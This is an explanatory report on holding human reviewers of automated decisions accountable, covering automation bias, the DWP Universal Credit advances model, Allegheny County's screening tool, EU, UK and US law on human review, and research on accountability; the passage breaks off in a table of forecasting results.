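# Personal Liability and Sign-off for People Who Review Automated Decisions

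## What does it mean to hold a person to account for checking an automated decision?

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a computer system's output before or after it takes effect. Welfare agencies, hospitals, lenders and police forces use it, and the law requires it in some fields. Some laws and employers also hold the reviewer personally responsible for a wrong decision. Supporters expect this to make reviewers careful, but critics expect reviewers to protect themselves one case at a time while nobody examines the thresholds and data that shape all the cases.

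### A caseworker and a flag

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since 2021, it has used a machine-learning model to pick out requests that look fraudulent. According to Counsel's *Good decision making*, the model gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold. A DWP employee then looks at the available information and approves or declines the advance. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that staff turned down about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million.

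This caseworker is a reviewer, a person who must check an automated output before or after it takes effect. DWP is both the provider (the organisation that builds a system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Many other agencies buy their systems from a vendor, so the provider and deployer are separate organisations. If the model flags an honest claimant and the caseworker accepts the flag, this is an escaped error, a wrong automated output that gets past the reviewer and takes effect.

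According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the caseworker sees no risk rating and does not learn that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes control cases into her queue, so she can infer little from a referral alone. These control cases let DWP measure the model, which it says finds fraud risk about three times as effectively as a random sample does, but they do not show whether the caseworker is really checking. For that, DWP would need to plant test cases that contain a known error.

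### How a reviewer comes to answer for a decision

Suppose a reviewer declines an honest request, and a family goes without money for several weeks. To psychologists, accountability is her expectation that she will have to explain and justify that decision to someone who can reward or punish her, and its effect depends heavily on who that person is.

The claimant might sue for damages. Broadly, a court would ask whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person in the job would have done, and so caused the loss. Many legal systems make the employer pay for negligence at work, so the caseworker usually doesn't have to. Personal liability exists only where the law requires the individual, and not just the employer, to pay damages or a penalty. It matters more for self-employed professionals than for salaried officials.

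Professional discipline is a warning, suspension or loss of licence from the body that licenses a profession. That body can discipline a radiologist for carelessly checking an automated reading of a scan, even if the patient was not harmed. Benefits caseworkers typically have no licence, so this kind of discipline doesn't apply to them.

An employer can warn reviewers, hold back a promotion or dismiss them without involving a court or a licensing body. This is probably the pressure that most reviewers feel from day to day, but it does not always push them towards accuracy, because an employer may hold them to account for something other than getting the decision right. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, gives two examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Advisers in Polish employment offices had the authority to override an algorithm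 that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

A criminal charge is the most serious of these threats and, for most reviewers, the least likely. Prosecutors usually have to prove something worse than an honest mistake, such as dishonesty, recklessness or gross negligence. A caseworker who took bribes to approve flagged requests would be much more likely to face charges than one who misread a bank statement.

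Accountability also differs in what is judged. Under process accountability, the caseworker has to justify how she reached the decision, including which documents she opened and what she made of them. Under outcome accountability, her supervisor looks only at whether the decision was right. If the system is usually correct, a careless reviewer can pass the outcome test for months, while bad luck can make a careful one fail.

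A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person, without which the output may not be used. It carries no penalty itself, but it ties one person to one decision at one time, so a claimant's lawyer knows whom to name and the employer can count mistakes per employee. It also matters which decisions need a sign-off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 and decided whether to send a report for investigation. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case, but not to agree with the system.

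The record proves that she approved the output, but it doesn't show how long she looked at it. It can also be wrong about what she did. *Unreliable numbers* points out that when a badly designed device mishandles a user's correction, its log may show the result as the user's own instruction. A signature also doesn't necessarily move responsibility away from the organisation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who reviews three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing system, and concludes that the organisation is still responsible for the frozen accounts. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the agent's human reviewer.

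The reviewer can still get the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the term to a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot, and who is blamed for failing to catch a drug that the chatbot should never have recommended.

### How checking fails

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in airline pilots and distinguished the errors of omission and commission it causes.

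A commission error means following a wrong automated output even though other available information contradicts it. Suppose a request appears in a caseworker's queue, and the claimant's tenancy agreement and bank statements both fit the claim. She declines it anyway because she feels there must be a reason it was sent to her. Hiding the score, as DWP does, should make this error less likely, but she may still treat the referral itself as a hint.

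An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not point it out. Caseworkers have few chances to make this error with the advances model, because they never see the requests that go straight to payment. They have more chances with another DWP tool. It searches claimants' online journal messages for certain words and phrases, adds up their weights, and marks a message as urgent if the total passes a chosen threshold, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). A claimant who is about to lose her home might describe it in words that are not on the list, and a caseworker used to opening the urgent messages first could leave her message until next week. The effect can be large. In a simulated flying task that Skitka reports in *Automation*, students with an automated aid missed on average 2.4 of the six events that the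 aid failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, further distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, the person never consults the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and defers to the machine anyway. Accountability can clearly help with the weak form, because a caseworker who has to show which documents she opened has a good reason to open them. Whether it helps with the strong form is much less clear, because she has already looked and trusts the system more than herself. Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that errors due to an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. If that is right, the problem for some of the Robodebt staff was their quotas, and personal pressure to be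 careful would not have given them more time.

### Errors in a case and errors in a setting

Each of these mistakes concerns a single claimant. A system-level error is a fault in a model or setting that shows in the pattern across many cases but may not be visible in any one of them.

DWP found what looks like one in its own model. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the year to March 2025, compared how often the model referred each group of claimants with how often caseworkers then refused the advance. If the model refers a group more often because that group contains more fraud, caseworkers should also refuse it more often. This was the case for claimants under 35. Claimants over 44 were more likely to be referred than the comparison group, aged 35 to 44, but less likely to then be refused. The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK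 nationals, but caseworkers refused the two groups at equivalent rates. DWP concluded that the model needed retraining but that it was reasonable to keep it running in the meantime. In July 2026 its permanent secretary wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about another assessment, this one of the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)).

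A caseworker could hardly have noticed any of this, because the fault appears only when someone adds up the referrals by age. When a 55-year-old's request arrives with its papers in order, she correctly approves it. The claimant has waited about an extra day, the median delay for flagged requests that staff went on to approve, and probably never complains.

DWP counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses the advance, so it measures the model's accuracy by caseworkers' decisions. If fear of approving a fraudster made caseworkers refuse more people, the model's measured accuracy would rise even if the model had not improved.

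A system setting is a choice that affects many cases at once. The usual ones are these:

| Setting | Example | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score above which DWP refers a request | The deployer's risk or data team |
| Data source | The claim data that go into the score, and the past cases used for training | The provider, with the deployer's technical staff |
| Default action | Automatic approval of requests that no control picks out | Senior managers and policy officials |
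| Routing rule | The mix of high-risk and control cases in the queue | The deployer's risk or data team |
| Override rule | A supervisor's approval for closing a high-scoring case in Allegheny County | The head of the agency |
| Workload | Cases per day and performance targets | Line managers |

The caseworker is not in the right-hand column. A central DWP unit, the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, owns the advances model. The department withholds details of the model's architecture and datasets from the public, saying they could help fraudsters. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, examined classified information about the model and closed its inquiry in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records the IMA's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor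 in the model. That does not by itself explain the higher referral rate, since other inputs can differ between nationalities.

Some separation of jobs is sensible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for declining performance across many reports. They also describe compliance officers who can order retraining, and expect people at the front line to pass warnings on to the others. For public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, favour oversight across a system's whole life, including the decision whether to use one at all. Personal liability is usually designed to fall on the person doing the real-time work.

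### The two hypotheses

The care hypothesis is that a reviewer with something to lose will check more carefully, for example by opening the bank statements. Checking takes effort and the system is usually right, so a reviewer who bears no consequences has little reason to keep looking. This is plausible, though the early evidence was mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable did better.

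The narrowing hypothesis, which has roots in accident research, is that pressure focuses attention on the individual case and away from the system's settings. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises the psychologist James Reason's view that blaming individuals separates an unsafe act from its context, which makes recurring error traps hard to find. Wolvaardt (2019), in *Blame does not keep patients safe*, argues that the next person in the job will repeat the error if the system doesn't change. The narrowing might happen in the reviewer's own thinking or among the people above her. Green (2021) argues that human oversight policies let agencies and vendors shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms do. On that account, the caseworker's signature reduces the pressure on her managers, whatever effect it has on her.

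Both hypotheses could be true of the same person, and Allegheny County shows how that might look. A technical glitch there fed wrong values into the risk model, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. They handled individual cases rather well. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, against around 30% of the others. They could still consult the original records, and apparently they did. Yet they do not seem to have detected the glitch. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. The study shows that workers can check cases well while a fault in the system persists. But it looked back at past decisions, and nobody varied how accountable the workers were, so we cannot tell whether pressure made them careful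 with cases or made them miss the glitch.

To test the care hypothesis fairly, researchers would tell some reviewers, chosen at random, that they will have to justify their decisions, and then give all reviewers the same planted test cases. The hypothesis would be supported if the accountable group let fewer errors through. It would be undermined if there were no difference, or if the accountable group let fewer errors through only because it overruled the system more often, whether or not the system was right. Reviewers could stop every error by rejecting every output, but their review would then be useless.

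The narrowing hypothesis is harder to test because it concerns something that most reviewers have no instructions to do. It would be supported if accountable reviewers reported fewer suspicious patterns than other reviewers with the same information, or if organisations examined their thresholds less often after introducing a sign-off. Finding that nobody examines the settings would not be enough, because perhaps nobody did before, or perhaps the reviewers cannot see them, like the DWP caseworker who does not know which of her referrals came from the model. Accountability could also have the opposite effect. A caseworker who will answer for every bad flag has a motive to complain about the threshold that produces them, and if reviewers under pressure made such complaints more often, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

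## What does the law require of the reviewer, and who pays when the decision is wrong?

As of December 2026, the main European, British and American statutes on AI and automated decisions require the deployer to arrange proper review and place some duties on the provider. An employed reviewer who approves a wrong output does not personally break any of these statutes. If she is held personally responsible, it is usually under the older law of negligence or the rules of her profession, and even then somebody else normally pays.

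### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants, creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable the reviewer to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

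Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider if it appears to present a serious risk. A company that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The Act sets no fine for an employee who fails to catch an error.

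People who work for themselves are an exception, because the Act's definition of a deployer includes an individual who uses a system under her own authority in her work. A freelance recruiter who screens candidates with an AI tool is therefore both the deployer and the reviewer, and she has the duties in Article 26.

The Act comes closest to requiring a sign-off when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and the system's log must identify them. EU or national law can waive the double check for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. Even here, the deployer, not the reviewers, breaks the rule by acting on an unconfirmed match.

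None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "AI Omnibus". It entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

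Until then, the main EU rule on reviewers is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, usually the deployer. A person who suffers damage can claim compensation from the controller or from a company that processes data on its behalf.

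Article 22 gives organisations a reason to involve a person, because a decision with real human involvement is not "solely" automated. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in this way. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman with a poor score a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused nearly all applicants with an insufficient score. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank employee make the final decision therefore does not take such a score outside Article 22, and the score's provider has duties of its own.

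National courts have also looked at what the human reviewers did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this review was much more than symbolic, partly because the company gave little evidence of the reviewers' qualifications. The reviewers themselves owed the drivers nothing under the GDPR.

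### The United Kingdom

In February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The old rule banned most significant decisions based solely on automated processing, while the new one generally allows them if the controller provides safeguards. The controller must tell people about such a decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

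Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling. Article 22D lets the government make regulations about what counts as meaningful. If DWP's caseworkers refused every flagged request after a glance, DWP would probably have to give claimants the safeguards, because their involvement would not be meaningful. The caseworkers themselves would have no duty to claimants under these articles.

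Public bodies in the UK also have a duty to inquire. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A caseworker who refuses an advance without opening the claimant's bank statements might well fail this test. But the decision is legally the minister's. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows the minister's benefit decisions to be made by an official, or by a computer that an official is responsible for operating. A claimant who wins a judicial review can have the decision quashed, but she rarely gets damages, and the caseworker pays nothing.

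Public law can also apply to system settings. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the vendor would not disclose its training data. A lower court had been reassured that an officer checked each match before anyone approached a member of the public. The Court of Appeal held that this check did not satisfy the force's equality duty, which required it to take reasonable steps to investigate the software itself.

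### Colorado and California

Colorado's new law on automated decisions, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers fields such as hiring, lending, housing and public benefits. If an automated system materially influenced an adverse decision, the person who receives it may ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output.

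These requirements are demanding for an individual case. But the definition doesn't require that the reviewer see data about other cases, so she could meet every requirement and still have no way to notice a badly chosen threshold.

The deployer must provide the review. The developer, Colorado's term for the provider, must supply documentation, including instructions for monitoring and human review. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, but they can still bring claims under existing law, such as those for discrimination.

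Colorado's Attorney General adopted detailed rules in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review. The most important rule for reviewers is that if a system gives a person a score, rank or recommendation and the deployer looks at it before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, this applies even to a hiring manager who interviews every candidate and reads work samples, if she also sees the AI scores.

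Under the rules, the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the decision was made, including whether the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Past decisions that went against the system's output also count in the employer's favour. A manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list cannot satisfy this test. Employers will probably respond by asking staff to document what they read, which is a form of process accountability. They may also want a few overrides on file, which could encourage reviewers to disagree with the system whether or not it is wrong.

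The presumption only determines whether the law covers a tool, and does not make anyone guilty of discrimination. Staney adds that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

Business groups opposed the presumption during the drafting. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the presumption in the October draft confused correlation with causation. It applied if the tool's output was consistent with the final decision, even when a trained reviewer had reached the same answer independently. Crenshaw argued that this removes the incentive to conduct human review at all. The objection has some force, because careful review no longer takes a tool outside the law automatically. But an employer that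 can prove the review was real still benefits from it, and without a presumption the employer could rely on a review that nobody had documented.

The act also replaced a 2024 Colorado law that never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act omits the earlier law's requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care. These were duties to examine a system as a whole. Some of this may survive in the developer's instructions. An August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), said developers should explain how to monitor a system, including with aggregate data where appropriate, but this is a weaker duty than having to assess the system. Colorado now requires less of the organisation that chooses the threshold, even though it requires more of the person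 who reviews a case.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a system falls outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This gives businesses a strong reason to appoint a reviewer, or at least to claim that they have one. A business that fails to meet this test is responsible.

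Health insurance laws come closer to regulating the individual reviewer. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Both laws regulate insurers, but they reserve the decision for a professional who could lose their licence. SB 1120 also requires insurers to review the tool's performance periodically.

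| Law | Who has the duty | What an employed reviewer faces under that law |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | No fine |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | No fine, unless she works for herself and is the deployer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller, which can include the provider of a score | No damages or fine |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Controller | No damages or fine |
| UK duty to inquire | Public authority | A court may quash her decision |
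| Colorado SB26-189 | Deployer and developer | No penalty |
| California privacy rules | The business that uses the system | No penalty |
| California SB 1120 | Insurer | No penalty of its own, but her licence may be at risk |

### Where personal exposure comes from

A reviewer's personal liability depends much more on her job than on which AI statute applies. A radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not software produced the report she signs. If she misses a tumour that a reasonable radiologist would have seen, she has been negligent, even if the system missed it too. The AI statutes may still matter indirectly, because a court can use them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

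A benefits caseworker, by contrast, probably owes claimants no duty of care. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1988), a man sued after an official wrongly refused him unemployment benefit. The Court of Appeal held that the official owed him no such duty, because Parliament had provided an appeal for correcting such mistakes. The case involved an older benefit and no algorithm, but the same reasoning would probably apply if a claimant sued a Universal Credit caseworker for careless checking. An official who deliberately abuses her powers can still be sued for misfeasance in public office.

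Professional rules can apply to a reviewer whom patients would find hard to sue. John Murphy, a medical director at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, refused to approve a patient's gallbladder surgery in advance. After a complaint, the state's medical board took up the case, and Murphy argued that he had made an insurance decision, not a medical one. In 1997 the Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed and held that the board had jurisdiction over him. Other states don't have to follow this ruling, but it shows why a law requiring a licensed physician to make the decision can put that physician personally at risk of discipline, even if the law itself sets no penalty for physicians.

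### Employers, indemnities and insurance

Even if a court finds the reviewer negligent, her employer will usually pay the damages. Most claimants prefer to sue the employer anyway, because it has more money.

Whether the employer can recover the money from the employee varies from country to country:

- In France, since the *Costedoat* judgment of 2000, employees who stay within the limits of their job are generally not liable to third parties at all.
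- In Spain, the victim can sue the employee directly, and the Civil Code lets an employer who has paid recover the money from the employee.
- German labour courts divide the loss by degree of fault. An employee normally pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and most or all of the loss for gross negligence.
- In the United States, federal employees are immune from most claims for negligence at work, and the claimant has to sue the government instead.

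The best-known English case is *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957). A lorry driver negligently injured his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the company's name to recover the money. The House of Lords allowed the claim by three votes to two. The result was so unpopular that insurers agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or misbehaved wilfully. In theory, an English reviewer may therefore have to reimburse her employer's insurer for a careless approval, but this hardly ever happens.

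An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. California's Labor Code requires employers to indemnify employees for losses they incur as a direct result of doing their job. Companies also use indemnities between themselves, and a provider with a strong market position may insist that its customers bear the cost of any claim. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* limits these agreements. A court hearing a discrimination claim must divide fault among deployers and developers, and a contract that shields one of them from liability for its own discriminatory acts is void. A developer can still rely on an indemnity if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended and the developer met its documentation duties.

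If a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 30% at fault and the deployer 70%, the developer would pay $30,000 and the deployer $70,000. The reviewer has no separate share, so her mistakes presumably count towards the deployer's 70%. The act expressly allows both companies to insure themselves.

Insurance covers most of the remaining personal financial risk. In England, state-backed schemes pay negligence claims against NHS trusts and general practices, so an NHS radiologist does not normally pay a patient out of her own pocket. The schemes don't protect her licence, and she would need separate cover for legal help in a disciplinary case. In the United States, an insurer that settles a malpractice claim for a named physician must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank. Hospitals consult it when deciding which physicians may practise there,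 so a settlement can damage a physician's reputation even when the insurer pays.

A victim may also be able to claim from the provider. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Under the directive, if a defective system misreads a scan and a careless radiologist misses the error, the manufacturer still owes the patient full damages, although national law may let it seek a contribution from the radiologist or her hospital afterwards.

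The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not help someone who loses a loan or a welfare payment because of a faulty model. Loan and welfare decisions are among those for which the law most often requires a human reviewer.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have changed little for most reviewers, because its preamble excluded harm from a human decision in which the AI had only given advice. The preamble's reason was that proving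 causation in such cases would be no harder than usual. The law of each member state would still have governed them.

### A signature without control

Courts applying national negligence law therefore have to decide what a reviewer's signature proves. In an article comparing Spain and France, the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that it proves little. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) reproduces the article's abstract. She argues that a court should ask whether the reviewer could really control the process and whether the reviewer used that control. She proposes four conditions for real control: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. A good record of who did what is useful evidence, but not a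 condition.

The DWP caseworker meets some of these conditions. She can read the claimant's documents and approve an advance that the model has flagged, so it is fair to hold her responsible if she ignores a tenancy agreement that clearly supports the claim. But she has no control over the hidden score or the threshold, so signing the files should not make her responsible if the model refers too many older claimants.

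Silva Urdaneta adds that to establish liability, the claimant must show that poor oversight caused the harm. Suppose a reviewer approves a wrong output without reading the file, but nothing in the file would have revealed the error. Her carelessness did not cause the harm, because a careful reviewer would have approved the output too. Many system-level errors are similarly undetectable from the file, so negligence claims against reviewers are a poor way to find them.

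In less clear cases, French courts can award damages for the loss of a chance. If a careful reading would have caught a tumour four times in ten and missing it cost the patient €100,000, the court could award about €40,000.

This argument might leave some victims with nobody to sue. Silva Urdaneta thinks that if the reviewer lacked control, the court should find out who controlled the technical and organisational conditions that mattered, rather than automatically moving liability to the deployer or provider. This is fair to defendants but hard on a claimant who does not know who set the threshold and cannot see the records. Spanish and French rules on evidence and employer liability differ enough that the same facts could lead to quite different results. If the law makes the employer pay for its reviewer's negligence, a claimant may be better off arguing that the reviewer was at fault.

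The argument is also weaker for professionals, who can refuse to sign. A radiologist who knows she has thirty seconds per scan has little control over the result, but by signing she tells the patient's doctor that a qualified person has read the scan. A court could reasonably find her at fault for giving that assurance at all, but it should then also ask who set the time limit.

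## Do people check automated advice more carefully when they must answer for the result?

Sometimes they do. In two experiments, students who had to answer for their performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. But in another experiment, telling people they were responsible for a decision did not make them check more. In nearly all of this research, the worst that participants could expect was an awkward interview, and researchers have barely tested the effect of a possible lawsuit or disciplinary hearing.

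### When accountability improves thinking

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the early 1980s, told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US government managers, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The forms that help need careful design, so that people expect to answer to someone whom they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

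Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research behind this view in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience that wants accuracy, is reasonably well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they decide than what they decide. Even then, accountability mainly corrects mistakes that come from paying too little attention. A caseworker who has been skipping the bank statements may start to read them, but expecting an interview won't help her tell a forged statement from a real one if she doesn't know how.

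An earlier experiment shows why the audience and the timing matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised one group complete confidentiality. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some knew this person was liberal, some knew the person was conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

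People who knew their audience's politics shifted their stated opinions towards it. Those who didn't know couldn't do this, and they thought in more complex ways if they wrote their thoughts down before stating a position. The researchers scored complexity by whether someone saw more than one side of an issue and connected the sides. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric got the lowest score, while someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of courts making mistakes scored higher. Accountable people who had already stated a position mostly wrote down reasons they were right.

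These participants all knew about the conversation before they took a position, so their defensiveness came from having committed themselves, not from learning about the conversation late. The study also measured how complex people's thoughts were but not whether their conclusions were correct, which is what matters for a reviewer of automated decisions.

The conditions are hard to meet at work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people in real jobs usually know who will judge them. A benefits caseworker knows her line manager and probably knows whether the manager worries more about fraud or about the backlog. According to *Do the Right Thing* (1999), a study of accountability among managers, people who must justify themselves sometimes favour information their superiors find acceptable over the most accurate information.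 In an advertising agency, people might favour numbers in the research department and intuition in the creative department.

The employer may also reveal what it wants to hear through its choice of software. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose that people conform to algorithms partly because their organisation treats the algorithm as legitimate, and not only because they trust its judgement or want to save effort. If that is right, an organisation that has just spent millions on a system is an audience whose views the caseworker already knows. The organisation could get closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by having a colleague from another office question the caseworker about a random sample of her decisions.

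*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) reviews 266 experiments from 211 articles. The most common effect of accountability in this literature is slower decisions, which usually means more effort. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, tested professional regulators as well as students on a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall of the facts and helped them avoid giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. This is encouraging for human review because many reviewers do similar work, but no automated system advised the regulators in this experiment.

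### Justifying the process or being right

Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability, where people answer for their method, over outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who must explain their method search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and are less inclined to keep investing in a failing choice. A common explanation is that outcome accountability puts people under stress without showing them how to do better, while process accountability reassures them that a sound method will protect them even if they are unlucky.

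Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods the evaluator would approve of, so they had to find one they could defend to anyone. Employees usually do know, so they may follow the approved procedure even if it is a bad one. This could happen under Colorado's new rules, which give employers a reason to document what their reviewers read. If a reviewer's form has a box for each of four documents, she will open those four and may see no reason to look for a fifth.

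How an evaluator asks may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain". They also contrast a friendly request to help someone understand with a demand to defend one's views. They suspect that earlier experiments treated the process groups more respectfully than the outcome groups, which would explain part of the difference between the two.

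The largest direct comparison favoured judging people on outcomes over judging them on process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They ran it inside a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. Over ten months, 1,850 people put probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. After the forecasters took a 90-minute training course, the researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process or on an equal mixture of the two.

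Half of the process score measured activity, including how often a forecaster updated her predictions and how many news links she clicked. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the competition, who rated how useful her written explanations were.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability forecast for each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), then adds up the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening. If it happens, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, her score is 1.125. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. The table gives the scores for each group's averaged forecasts.

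| What forecasters answered for | Training | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | 0.28 |
| Accuracy | No | 0.27 |
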